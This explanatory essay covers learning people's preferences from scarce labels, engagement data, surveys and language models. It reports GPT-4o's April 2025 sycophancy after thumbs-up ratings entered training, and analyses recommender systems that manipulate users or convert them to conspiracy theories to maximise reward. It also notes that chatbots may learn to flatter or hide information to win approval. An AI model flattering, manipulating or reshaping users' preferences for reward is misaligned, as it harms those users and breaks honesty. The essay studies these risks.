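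Comparisons alone don't provide scores that a learner can use in this way, because they determine only the difference in score between two answers to the same question. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one question, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but no single threshold separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, because one preferred answer scores only 1 while one rejected answer scores 100.

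PerSPL corrects this by penalising the model when the two scores in a labelled pair, r₁ and r₂, don't average zero. The penalty is ((r₁ + r₂)/2)². In the example, perfect centring would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0 would separate the two scores in each pair.

The learner then uses a person's own comparisons to estimate the probability that she would choose an answer with a given score. It assumes only that this probability never falls as the score rises. It labels an unlabelled answer "preferred" for her if the probability is above a chosen level, such as 80 per cent, and "rejected" if it is below a lower one, such as 20 per cent. It leaves the answers in between unlabelled. It then retrains the scoring model from scratch on the comparisons and these pseudo-labels, and repeats the process.

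Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on four datasets, two with simulated users and two with real ones. The most realistic is Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots. They used data from 38 active users, with 25 comparisons from each of 19 people and 12 from each of the other 19, who were new to the model. PerSPL predicted 83.0 per cent of the first group's remaining choices and 81.0 per cent of the second group's. The best competing method predicted 81.3 and 78.4 per cent.

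The competing methods used no unlabelled answers, but other differences between the methods may also explain part of these gaps. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the unlabelled data more directly on two of the other datasets. One consists of human ratings with simulated users, and the other of real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Effect of adding unlabelled answers | People in the original training | New people |
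|---|---|---|
| With centred scores | gains of 0.5 to 1.8 points | gains of 0 to 0.6 points |
| Without centred scores | losses of 2.9 to 6.5 points | losses of 1.1 to 7.1 points |

So pseudo-labels hurt when the scores weren't comparable and helped slightly when they were. Centring had almost no effect with labelled comparisons alone, so someone who tested the model only on ordinary comparisons would probably have missed the problem.

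The benefit also depended on where the unlabelled answers came from. In a test with simulated users and one label in five reversed, unlabelled answers raised accuracy by 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled answers, but by only 0.7 points when they all came from different models. Extending labels to unfamiliar material is therefore likely to help less.

PerSPL has only twelve comparisons from each person, but it builds on the internal representations of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that already scores answers for people in general. Without any personal labels, Skywork-Reward-V2 predicted 80.3 per cent of the choices made by the 19 people in the original training and 76.9 per cent of those made by new people. The personal labels and the unlabelled pool together added about three to four percentage points.

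This background knowledge may also explain why PerSPL's lead over its strongest competitor was largest, at 6.7 points, when half of the labels were reversed, so that the labels contained no information about what people wanted. This result is similar to the one with GPT-2.

Every user still has to provide some labels. Xu and colleagues need these labels to work out which scores go with the answers a particular person prefers, and they present the method as a way of learning from a few examples. They suggest that a future version should choose which comparisons to ask for. This could help more than a larger unlabelled pool, as the example of the viewer's film evening before an early shift shows.

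### When the "unlabelled" data already contains preferences

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a larger gain, but its "unlabelled" data still contains preference labels. Both its labelled and unlabelled data consist of comparisons between answers, and only the labelled data also marks each answer as good, normal or bad.

The paper's reward model gives each answer a probability for every whole-number score from 1 to 9, so it can express uncertainty. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the probability that A's score is higher:

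P(A beats B) = Σ P(A scores s) × P(B scores less than s), summed over s from 1 to 9.

Suppose answer A is equally likely to score 5 or 8, and answer B is certain to score 6. A then has a 50% chance of winning. If A is labelled good, training shifts its probability towards scores of 7 to 9, and A becomes almost certain to win. The range is 4 to 6 for normal answers and 1 to 3 for bad ones. Comparisons without quality levels can still train the same model by shifting preferred answers towards higher scores and rejected answers towards lower ones.

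The researchers tested this on role-playing conversations. They had about 31,000 examples with quality levels and added an equal number of general comparisons without quality levels. The overall score is the average of four measures, including how often the model ranks a good answer first.

| Reward model | Role-play data only | With general comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 63.5 | 66.3 |
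| Ordinal model without quality levels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal model with quality levels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The general comparisons raised the score of the model with quality levels by 4.8 points and the scores of the models without quality levels by 2.8 and 3.8 points, so most of the gain came from having more comparisons. Using quality levels added 1.1 points on role-play data alone and 2.1 points on the mixture. This suggests that a modest number of absolute judgements can make a larger set of comparisons more useful, at least when the judgements are good.

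The levels were less useful when their quality was doubtful. For general data, the researchers used an AI system to assign them, with simple manual corrections. Adding these levels raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1 to 67.3 per cent on a test of tasks with verifiable answers, but lowered it from 91.3 to 88.9 per cent on another common test. The researchers suspect that the AI's labels were noisy for tasks without a clear right answer, which are also the tasks where people's preferences matter most.

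### Unlabelled answers are not unlabelled behaviour

The methods use the word "unlabelled" for very different things.

| Method | Labelled data | Unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, with known rewards | Simulated people's behaviour, with their goals | The same people's behaviour in other tasks, without their goals |
| Shah and colleagues, without known rewards | None, but the method assumes near-optimality | Simulated people's behaviour |
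| SURF | Comparisons of an agent's clips | Other clips of the agent |
| SSPO | Comparisons of answers | Single answers to other questions |
| PerSPL | A few comparisons from each person | Answers that everyone shares |
| Ordinal reward model | Comparisons with quality levels | Comparisons without quality levels |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about records of what a person chose. SSPO's pool contains answers for a model to judge, not a record of choices, and the model doesn't need to explain why anybody chose them. On Chatbot Arena, the pool originally came with people's choices, but Xu and colleagues removed them before training.

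SSPO and PerSPL are therefore better evidence about how to save money on labels than about whether behaviour reveals preferences. They are consistent with the theorem, because both start from comparisons and assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. If every comparison were reversed, the same procedures would learn to rank the worse answers higher, and would do the same with thousands of unlabelled answers.

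Shah and colleagues' experiments are closer to the original problem because their unlabelled data is behaviour that contains systematic errors. Their method failed completely without known goals or a starting assumption of competence, which supports the theorem's practical lesson. But their simulated people, each with one fixed bias, are far simpler than the viewer.

Pseudo-labels for her log would be accurate only if something in the log distinguished the evenings she wanted from those she regretted. Experiments on chatbot answers can't show whether her log contains such information.

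## What have online platforms found about clicks and satisfaction?

Online platforms record what millions of people do and occasionally ask some of them whether they liked what they saw. This makes platforms the largest practical test of how much behaviour reveals about preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that surveys generally produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms collect by watching what users do.

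Platforms therefore mostly rank posts and videos by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Like the economist who watched Nina buy soup, a platform that ranks this way assumes that people engage with what they want.

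### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and ask whether the host should refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the number of crisps eaten, and refilling the bowl may make things worse.

They turn this into a model of someone watching a stream of clips. An impulsive part of her, which they call system 1, reacts to the current clip. If the clip hooks it, she watches the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective part, system 2, looks ahead and decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all.

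Let m be the chance that a clip hooks her, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Let q be the chance, after each clip, that the reflective part still wants more. While it does, each clip is worth v to her on average, and once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing. Every clip also costs her 1, the value of what she could have done instead, such as sleeping. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) clips, and then watches another m/(1 − m) because she is hooked. So

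clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

value to her = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − m/(1 − m).

If the value would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. Suppose she wants ten clips (q = 0.9), each worth 1.5 to her, and the platform gradually increases the moreishness of its clips without making them any better.

| Chance that a clip hooks her | Clips watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
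| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The platform records longer and longer sessions until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that produces the most engagement gives the user zero value. In this example, that happens at 15 clips.

Suppose the platform had instead found clips that never hook her but hold her interest for longer, so that she wants 13 of them. She would again watch 13 clips, but they would be worth 6.5 to her instead of 2. Her session is equally long in both cases, so even a platform that aimed only to make her happy could choose the wrong clips. Someone writing a browser plug-in to reorder her feed for her benefit would have the same problem.

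Moreish clips aren't always bad for her, because they may also be more enjoyable. If the average value of a clip rose steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as m rose from 0 to 1, she would be best off at m = 0.5, where she would watch 11 clips worth 6 in total. At m = 0.8, she would watch 14 clips, but their total worth would be only 4.2. Engagement can also mislead a platform when nothing hooks her. For example, twelve clips worth 1.3 each leave her worse off than ten worth 1.5 each. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. A platform needs evidence other than engagement to know whether its content meets these conditions.

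A little survey data can supply the missing information. If a viewer says she wants to watch about ten clips and her log shows 13, the three extra clips give m/(1 − m) = 3, so m is 0.75. With only the log, the platform could not have ruled out that she wanted all 13. A platform could also ask people how they felt about their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish.

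Assuming the model holds, some behaviour is informative too. Longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest moreish content, because the reflective part of the user decides whether to visit. Occasionally suggesting a break should have little effect on people who still want to watch, but should help those who are only hooked to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs some prior idea of what such features do to users, and can't get it from the data.

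They also say they treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's actual ones. Most people would probably accept this for crisps, but it is a normative assumption. If the impulsive part's wants counted instead, the evenings with 13 moreish clips would be a success.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to test whether engagement matches what people say they want. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, and hid them from view while it did so. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

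Each participant then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

The table gives the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the baseline in standard deviations, which measure how much the baseline tweets vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
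|---|---|
| Users want to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, people preferred the tweets the algorithm chose by a tiny margin, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the baseline. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so time spent made it look like a clearer improvement than users' own answers did.

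The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's timeline, mostly because people preferred not to see tweets from their political opponents or tweets attacking their own side. Hostility towards opponents was about the same in both timelines. Ranking by stated preference might therefore give people what they want while showing them fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues caution that the engagement algorithm had selected about half of the tweets in this small pool, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

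The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring. The audit also can't show that answers reflect people's preferences better than clicks do, since someone may enjoy an angry tweet and be ashamed to say so. It does show that using answers instead of clicks leads to a noticeably different timeline.

### Interpreting clicks through a complaint button

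Twitter can't ask every user about every tweet, but some users volunteer an opinion by pressing a button. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used one such button to interpret more common behaviour. They studied Twitter's automatic notifications, such as a message that several friends had liked a tweet. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, or click on it and then reply, retweet or watch a video.

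The researchers treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. They assume that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value. Pressing this button is their anchor, the only behaviour whose meaning they assume.

Suppose users receive 10,000 notifications and value half of them, as the researchers start by assuming. They press "See less often" on 100, all of which must be among the 5,000 they don't value, so they press it on 2 per cent of those 5,000. If they reply to 500 notifications and press "See less often" on one of them, the 2 per cent rate implies that they don't value about 50 of the 500. They therefore value about 90 per cent of the notifications they reply to.

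This simple version assumes that users are equally likely to complain about an unvalued notification whatever else they did. Suppose they clicked on 1,000 notifications and complained about 30 of them. If users complain about 2 per cent of unvalued notifications, 1,500 of those they clicked on would have to be unvalued, which is more than the total. Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem when their simplest model gave negative probabilities for almost every behaviour. Users often need to open a tweet before they know that they dislike it, so people who click are also more likely to complain.

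They therefore let the complaint rate depend on whether the user had clicked on or opened the notification. To estimate the new rate, they needed to know how often people click on notifications they don't value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that users valued none of these and half of those the algorithm chose. If users click on 8 per cent of random notifications, they also click on 8 per cent of the 5,000 unvalued ones, which is 400. Thirty complaints about 400 notifications is a rate of 7.5 per cent. At that rate, one complaint among 500 replies implies about 13 unvalued notifications, so the new estimate is that users value 97 per cent of the notifications they reply to.

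With three days of data from millions of users, the correction made a large difference.

| Behaviour | Probability of value, without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

Their method can also learn what combinations of behaviour mean. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (91 per cent) if the notification had brought the user there, but much weaker evidence (64 per cent) if the user was already in the app when they clicked the notification.

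A rare signal can therefore make a lot of ordinary behaviour interpretable if several assumptions hold. The anchor must depend on value whatever else the user does, and no other behaviour may depend on the anchor. A press must also be equally strong evidence about value whether or not the user clicked first. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using the "favourite" button as a positive anchor, but people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation politely.

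"See less often" could fail for the late-night viewer, because at midnight she is hooked and unlikely to think of complaining about a clip. If she never presses the button on the clips she later regrets, the method will count them all as clips she valued. For the method to work, she would have to press it about equally often on every kind of clip she doesn't value, or the researchers would have to know how the rate varies.

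The assumption that users never value random notifications is also doubtful. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise clicks without raising value. They judged their results by whether the probabilities looked sensible, such as whether a retweet counted for more than a click, and they also suggest checking the estimates against survey answers. They acknowledge how much their method depends on the designer, who defines "value" by choosing the anchor and the links between behaviours.

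### Predicting the missing survey answers

A platform that runs surveys can use the responses to predict how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that survey ratings contain information about satisfaction that engagement data lacks, but that platforms have ratings for only a tiny fraction of what users watch or read.

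Christakopoulou and colleagues train two networks together. An imputation network learns from surveys to predict how satisfied users were with everything they consumed. A policy network chooses what to recommend, and its reward includes the predicted satisfaction. It learns through REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely in future if it earned a high reward. The predicted survey answers are in effect pseudo-labels, like those that SSPO assigns to chatbot answers. The researchers report that offline analysis and live experiments on a large commercial platform showed promise for improving users' experience.

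This is evidence that a few labels can be useful at a realistic scale, perhaps even when the platform can't infer from the log what each person wanted. Suppose 60 per cent of people who have a certain kind of evening say they were satisfied with it. The network can then only predict a 60 per cent chance that the viewer was satisfied, whether or not she was. But if another selection of clips leads to evenings that satisfy 70 per cent of people, the platform can still learn to prefer that selection. An average may be enough for choosing between feeds, but an assistant can't use it to determine whether to send this particular viewer to bed.

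The averages will be wrong if the people who answer surveys are more or less satisfied than those who don't. Suppose half of 1,000 viewers are satisfied, and 4 per cent of the satisfied viewers but only 2 per cent of the others answer the survey. The platform receives 20 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that two thirds of its viewers are satisfied. Surveying ten times as many people would give the same fraction.

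Researchers have also tried to do without survey data. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to extract ratings from customers' clicks on a company's website, without training on surveys. The ratings agreed reasonably well with actual survey answers and predicted purchases better than the survey did. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues) likewise tries to learn a hidden reward from feedback whose meaning nobody has specified.

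Both methods require an assumption about how satisfaction affects behaviour. That assumption may well be right for customers who visit a shop to buy something, but predicting purchases can't test it, because a purchase is also behaviour. The comparison with surveys does test it, but required people's answers as well as data on their behaviour.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes several ways to make up for scarce questionnaire answers, such as reconstructing the missing ones or splitting satisfaction into smaller, more frequent rewards. It concludes that most existing methods still use behaviour as a stand-in for satisfaction, make strong causal assumptions, or train on data collected beforehand. The few answers are hard to reconcile with the much larger volume of behavioural data, especially in systems that keep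 learning while people use them.

### Thumbs up for flattery

Explicit feedback can also be misleading when a system is trained to maximise it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

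ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had added these ratings as an extra reward signal in training. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

Adding even a modest extra signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 7, but 60 per cent of users give the honest answer a thumbs-up and 75 per cent give the flattering one a thumbs-up. If the developers add one point for every ten percentage points of approval, the flattering answer scores 14.5 and the honest one 14.

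The new model had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. The update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But checking a model with the same kind of evidence used to train it is a weak test, because users who like being flattered will also approve of the flattering model in a trial.

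A thumbs-up shows what someone likes much more clearly than a click does. But people give it for how pleasant an answer is as well as how useful it is, and training can increase one without the other. The users in this case probably liked the answers at the time, just as the viewer may like each clip while it is playing.

### When the platform changes the person

Platforms try to find out what people want, but they can also change it. The Twitter audit's baseline was tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but people often follow accounts because the algorithm showed them those accounts. Milli and colleagues point out that over time the algorithm also shapes the baseline they measured it against.

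Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a sharper case in an appendix to their paper. A system shows someone a manipulative advertisement, she buys the product, and the system infers that she really likes it. Their formalism covers this case too, because a complete policy includes what she does after seeing such an advertisement.

Suppose she acts perfectly on her preferences as long as nobody manipulates her, and after the advertisement she buys a gadget she would never otherwise have bought. Three explanations fit everything she does.

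| What she wants after the advertisement | How she chooses after it |
|---|---|
| The gadget | Rationally |
| The gadget | The advertisement controls her, and happens to make her do what she now wants |
| The same as before | The advertisement controls her and makes her act against her wants |

If she wanted the same things as before and still chose rationally, she would not have bought the gadget. Her behaviour rules out only that combination.

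Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test based on regret. A system overrides someone's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her actions lose a lot of value by her own reward function. The test captures what is wrong with the advertisement, but applying it requires knowing her reward function, which nobody can infer from her behaviour.

A system that maximises expected reward may manipulate a user even if it is nearly certain that her original preferences still apply afterwards. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that they do, and that leaving her alone is worth 5 to her. It could instead make her crave something very easy to provide, which would be worth 4.9 by her original preferences and 100 by the new ones. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 4.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 5.9, which is more than 5, so the system would do it.

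The definition also has the awkward consequence that, if she makes mistakes of her own, a system that fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which preferences a system should serve when people's preferences change. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, even if he were to become a believer. Seeing one would convert him, and he would then want to keep seeing them, even if he were to stop believing. He values the first at −100 and each later one at 100. If a system judges each moment by what Bob wants at that moment and adds up the values, the total is positive from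 the third conspiracy theory onwards, so the system has reason to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time pursue essentially this objective.

Neither more data about Bob nor labels would help. In the earlier cases, an honest answer could settle what someone wanted, but Bob answers honestly both before and after his conversion, and his answers conflict. Retraining the system on his latest answers wouldn't solve this, because the converted Bob would ask for more.

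Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can reverse the intuition that the original Bob should count. Suppose the system encourages Bob to exercise, which he hates at first but would never want to give up once he is used to it. Many of us would then side with the later Bob. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so our different judgements must depend on something it leaves out.

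They compare eight objectives that a system might pursue, and find a serious weakness in each. Four of them show the range.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may change her so that she is easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The system can manipulate her freely if she approves afterwards |
| The person at the start | The system may hold her to wishes that she has outgrown |
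| Every version of her, compared with the system doing nothing | The system may be allowed to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues liken the second objective to the usual way of training chatbots, which uses people's judgements of finished answers. They warn that, without special measures, a chatbot might learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information, and GPT-4o's flattery fits that description.

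Planning over a shorter period removes some of a system's incentives to influence people, because it has less time to benefit from doing so, but it can create others. For example, clickbait raises engagement today but reduces users' trust in the platform later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

The objective that requires every version of a person to agree is the most careful of the four, but it would do little for the viewer. At ten in the evening she would welcome a reminder to go to bed, but at midnight she would rather watch another clip, so an app following this rule could not send the reminder. Someone would also have to decide what "doing nothing" means for an app that already plays the next clip automatically. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often manage, without any theory of how to do it, to help friends whose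 wishes change.

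## Do language models learn human preferences without labels?

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and nobody gives it preference labels at this stage. Yet if we describe the late-night viewer's evenings to a capable model and ask what she probably wants, we get a sensible answer. The answer might be that she would rather sleep, that clips that play automatically make it hard to stop, and that she could try charging her phone in another room.

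Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can separate people's preferences from their errors by observing behaviour without making a normative assumption. Engineers then trained language models on human text without specifying a theory of either, and the models now describe both much as we do. A critic could fairly conclude that the impossibility result doesn't matter in practice.

### Stated wants in text

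Writing is something people do, so text is also a record of behaviour, but it contains far more than a viewing log does. People write that they stayed up watching clips again and hate themselves for it, that a holiday was worth every penny, or that a friend is about to make a terrible mistake. Each of these statements can serve as a preference label if someone chooses to treat it as one. Rohin Shah's rule is to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go, and applying it would turn a large part of the internet into labelled data.

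Training a model to predict text doesn't determine which words express wanting and which express dread. If a language were exactly like English except that "want" and "dread" had swapped meanings, along with every similar pair of words, a model could learn to predict it just as accurately as English. A translator might notice that its speakers keep eating the food they "dread" and work out that the meanings were swapped, but only by assuming that people usually eat what they want. We don't notice this assumption when we read English because we already know how English speakers use the words.

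Armstrong remarks that people write for other people and leave much unsaid, which is a reason to doubt that text contains enough labels. The most widely shared preferences may be the ones people state least often. For example, someone writing a recipe will say how long to boil the potatoes, but not that the food should be safe to eat.

Preferences that people leave unstated still affect what they write, so a language model can learn some of them from text. For example, a model can't predict crime novels well without representing in some way that guests don't want to be poisoned. Text provides the least evidence about preferences in situations that nobody has written about, and Armstrong expects our own judgement to start failing in many of these too. People also write many things to sell something, flatter someone or excuse themselves, and these may not reflect their actual preferences.

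### Describing a preference and acting on it

A model that predicts text well has to represent many people's preferences, including those of an advertiser who wants the viewer to keep watching. The model can use the same information about tired people and autoplay to write advice for the viewer or a plan to keep her awake. The system will help her only if something selects her preferences, out of all those the model can describe, as the ones the system acts on.

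John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Alignment by Default* (2020) that it might be easy to pick out human values from the concepts a model learns without labels. A good predictor of the world needs concepts such as "tree", because it can't track every molecule in a forest. If human values are a similarly natural concept, a powerful unsupervised learner may form that concept before anyone labels anything. A little supervision would then be enough to identify it.

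This could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model has a million candidate concepts, one of which matches what the viewer wants, and each well-chosen question rules out half of those that remain. Twenty truthful answers would be enough to identify the right one, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

Wentworth nevertheless gave alignment by default only about a 10 per cent chance. The model might form a subtly wrong concept, or a few examples might pick out a similar concept instead of the right one. For instance, "what she wants" and "what she would admit to wanting" are the same on most evenings. A learner can tell two concepts apart by asking about cases where they differ, but her answers would always fit the second, because they are what she admits to wanting.

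### Earlier doubts about learned concepts

In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay written when supervised learning dominated the field, Christiano had advised against relying on such concepts. He considered a system that learns to recognise scenes with people in them. If engineers trained it to reproduce human labels, he expected more capable versions to match those labels more closely. He thought researchers shouldn't count on an unsupervised system to learn which scenes really contain people, and so to be right even where the labellers were wrong. His warning applied especially to messier concepts such as "good" or "what Hugh wants".

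He was making a claim about research strategy at the time. He called the optimistic view "a very reasonable hypothesis" and expected future systems to learn the meaning of a new word quickly, as language models now do. But his distinction still applies, because a model that predicts labellers perfectly will also predict their mistakes.

Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, raised a different doubt, that a system trained only for prediction might, with enough resources, describe people in much finer terms than they use for their values. For example, people say they want to be "healthy" without specifying what each organ should do. Today, both descriptions may lead to the same actions. But if technology improves, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve their present organs would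 refuse.

One reader objected that this argument would also apply to people, whose brains encode the world differently from one another, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn what its people value. The reader thought the central difficulty was generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway. Steiner replied that training data doesn't determine how to generalise beyond it, so the missing information has to come from the model and the training procedure. He thought people would have to work hard to supply that information for values. The reader answered that some of it could come from what the system had learned on other tasks.

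The reader also proposed that the system find every reasonable way to generalise from what it had seen, construct cases where these generalisations disagree, and ask people about those cases. Steiner doubted that people could give reliable answers about what an AI should do with the distant future.

Results from language models have so far supported the reader's view on everyday matters. People write about health rather than cell organelles, so using the same concepts helps a model predict their writing. Steiner's argument was mostly about systems with far greater resources, so this success doesn't refute it. The reader's procedure is itself semi-supervised, because people have to answer the questions.

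### Looking for truth by consistency alone

A few years later, researchers tried to find a particular concept inside language models without using labels. They began with truth, which is easier to check than preference. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No". The language model converts each statement into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe, which is a small formula, then turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true. Burns and colleagues adjusted the probe to minimise

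(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small if the probe confidently rejects at least one of the statements. They called the method contrast-consistent search, or CCS.

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
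| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. Swapping the two probabilities for every question never changes the loss, so the method can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. The same ambiguity exists between a reward function and its reverse. Burns and colleagues dealt with it by reporting the accuracy of whichever direction did better, which requires knowing some correct answers. Only one bit of information is missing, and if the probe is accurate, a few questions with known answers can supply it.

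The larger problem is that arbitrary features also satisfy the consistency condition, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe that counts "Yes" as true for every question about animals and "No" as true for every other question has zero loss, although it has nothing to do with truth. There are 2^100 ways to answer a hundred yes-or-no questions, and all of them satisfy the condition.

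A simple probe can't represent most of these, so in practice it finds whatever feature stands out most in the activations, which could be whether a statement agrees with the opinion of a character in the prompt. CCS first subtracts the average difference between "Yes" and "No" statements, because otherwise the wording would stand out most. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, point out that CCS then implicitly assumes knowledge is the next most prominent feature. If it isn't, choosing the better of the two directions won't help.

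### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, present the strongest experimental challenge to the claim that labels are needed. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples, and searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another. A pretrained model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions or please users. The score of a set of labels is

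α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets how much predictability counts.

1. Start with a few examples, such as eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the examples labelled so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the best score.
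4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. Otherwise usually reject it, and do so more strictly as the search goes on.

The search can revisit examples, so it can correct early mistakes. Without the check for contradictions, it may give every example the same label, which makes the labels very predictable but useless. This almost always happened in the preference task.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is "lying is more harmless than honesty" and the reverse. The second is "cheating on a program's automatic tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and the reverse. Only one claim in each pair can be true. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

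| Claims marked true | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.7 | −1.43 |
| One of each | 0.4 | −3.67 |

The rule against contradictions allows all three rows, just as CCS allows a probe for falsehood. The first row scores better than the second because, in the model's training text, people call honesty "harmless" more readily than lying. ICM can therefore resolve the sign without new labels, but only because people had already used the word this way.

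### What the method achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on versions of Llama 3.1. The three tasks were judging solutions to school mathematics problems, spotting answers that repeat common misconceptions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. They trained the models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels or, in the preference task, on ordinary human labels.

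| Task | ICM labels | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| Truthfulness | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to preferences. Each human training label came from one person, while the test counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of four people. ICM's lead therefore shows that a model can predict a majority's judgement slightly better without labels than with one person's opinion of each pair, but not that the model learned what any particular person prefers.

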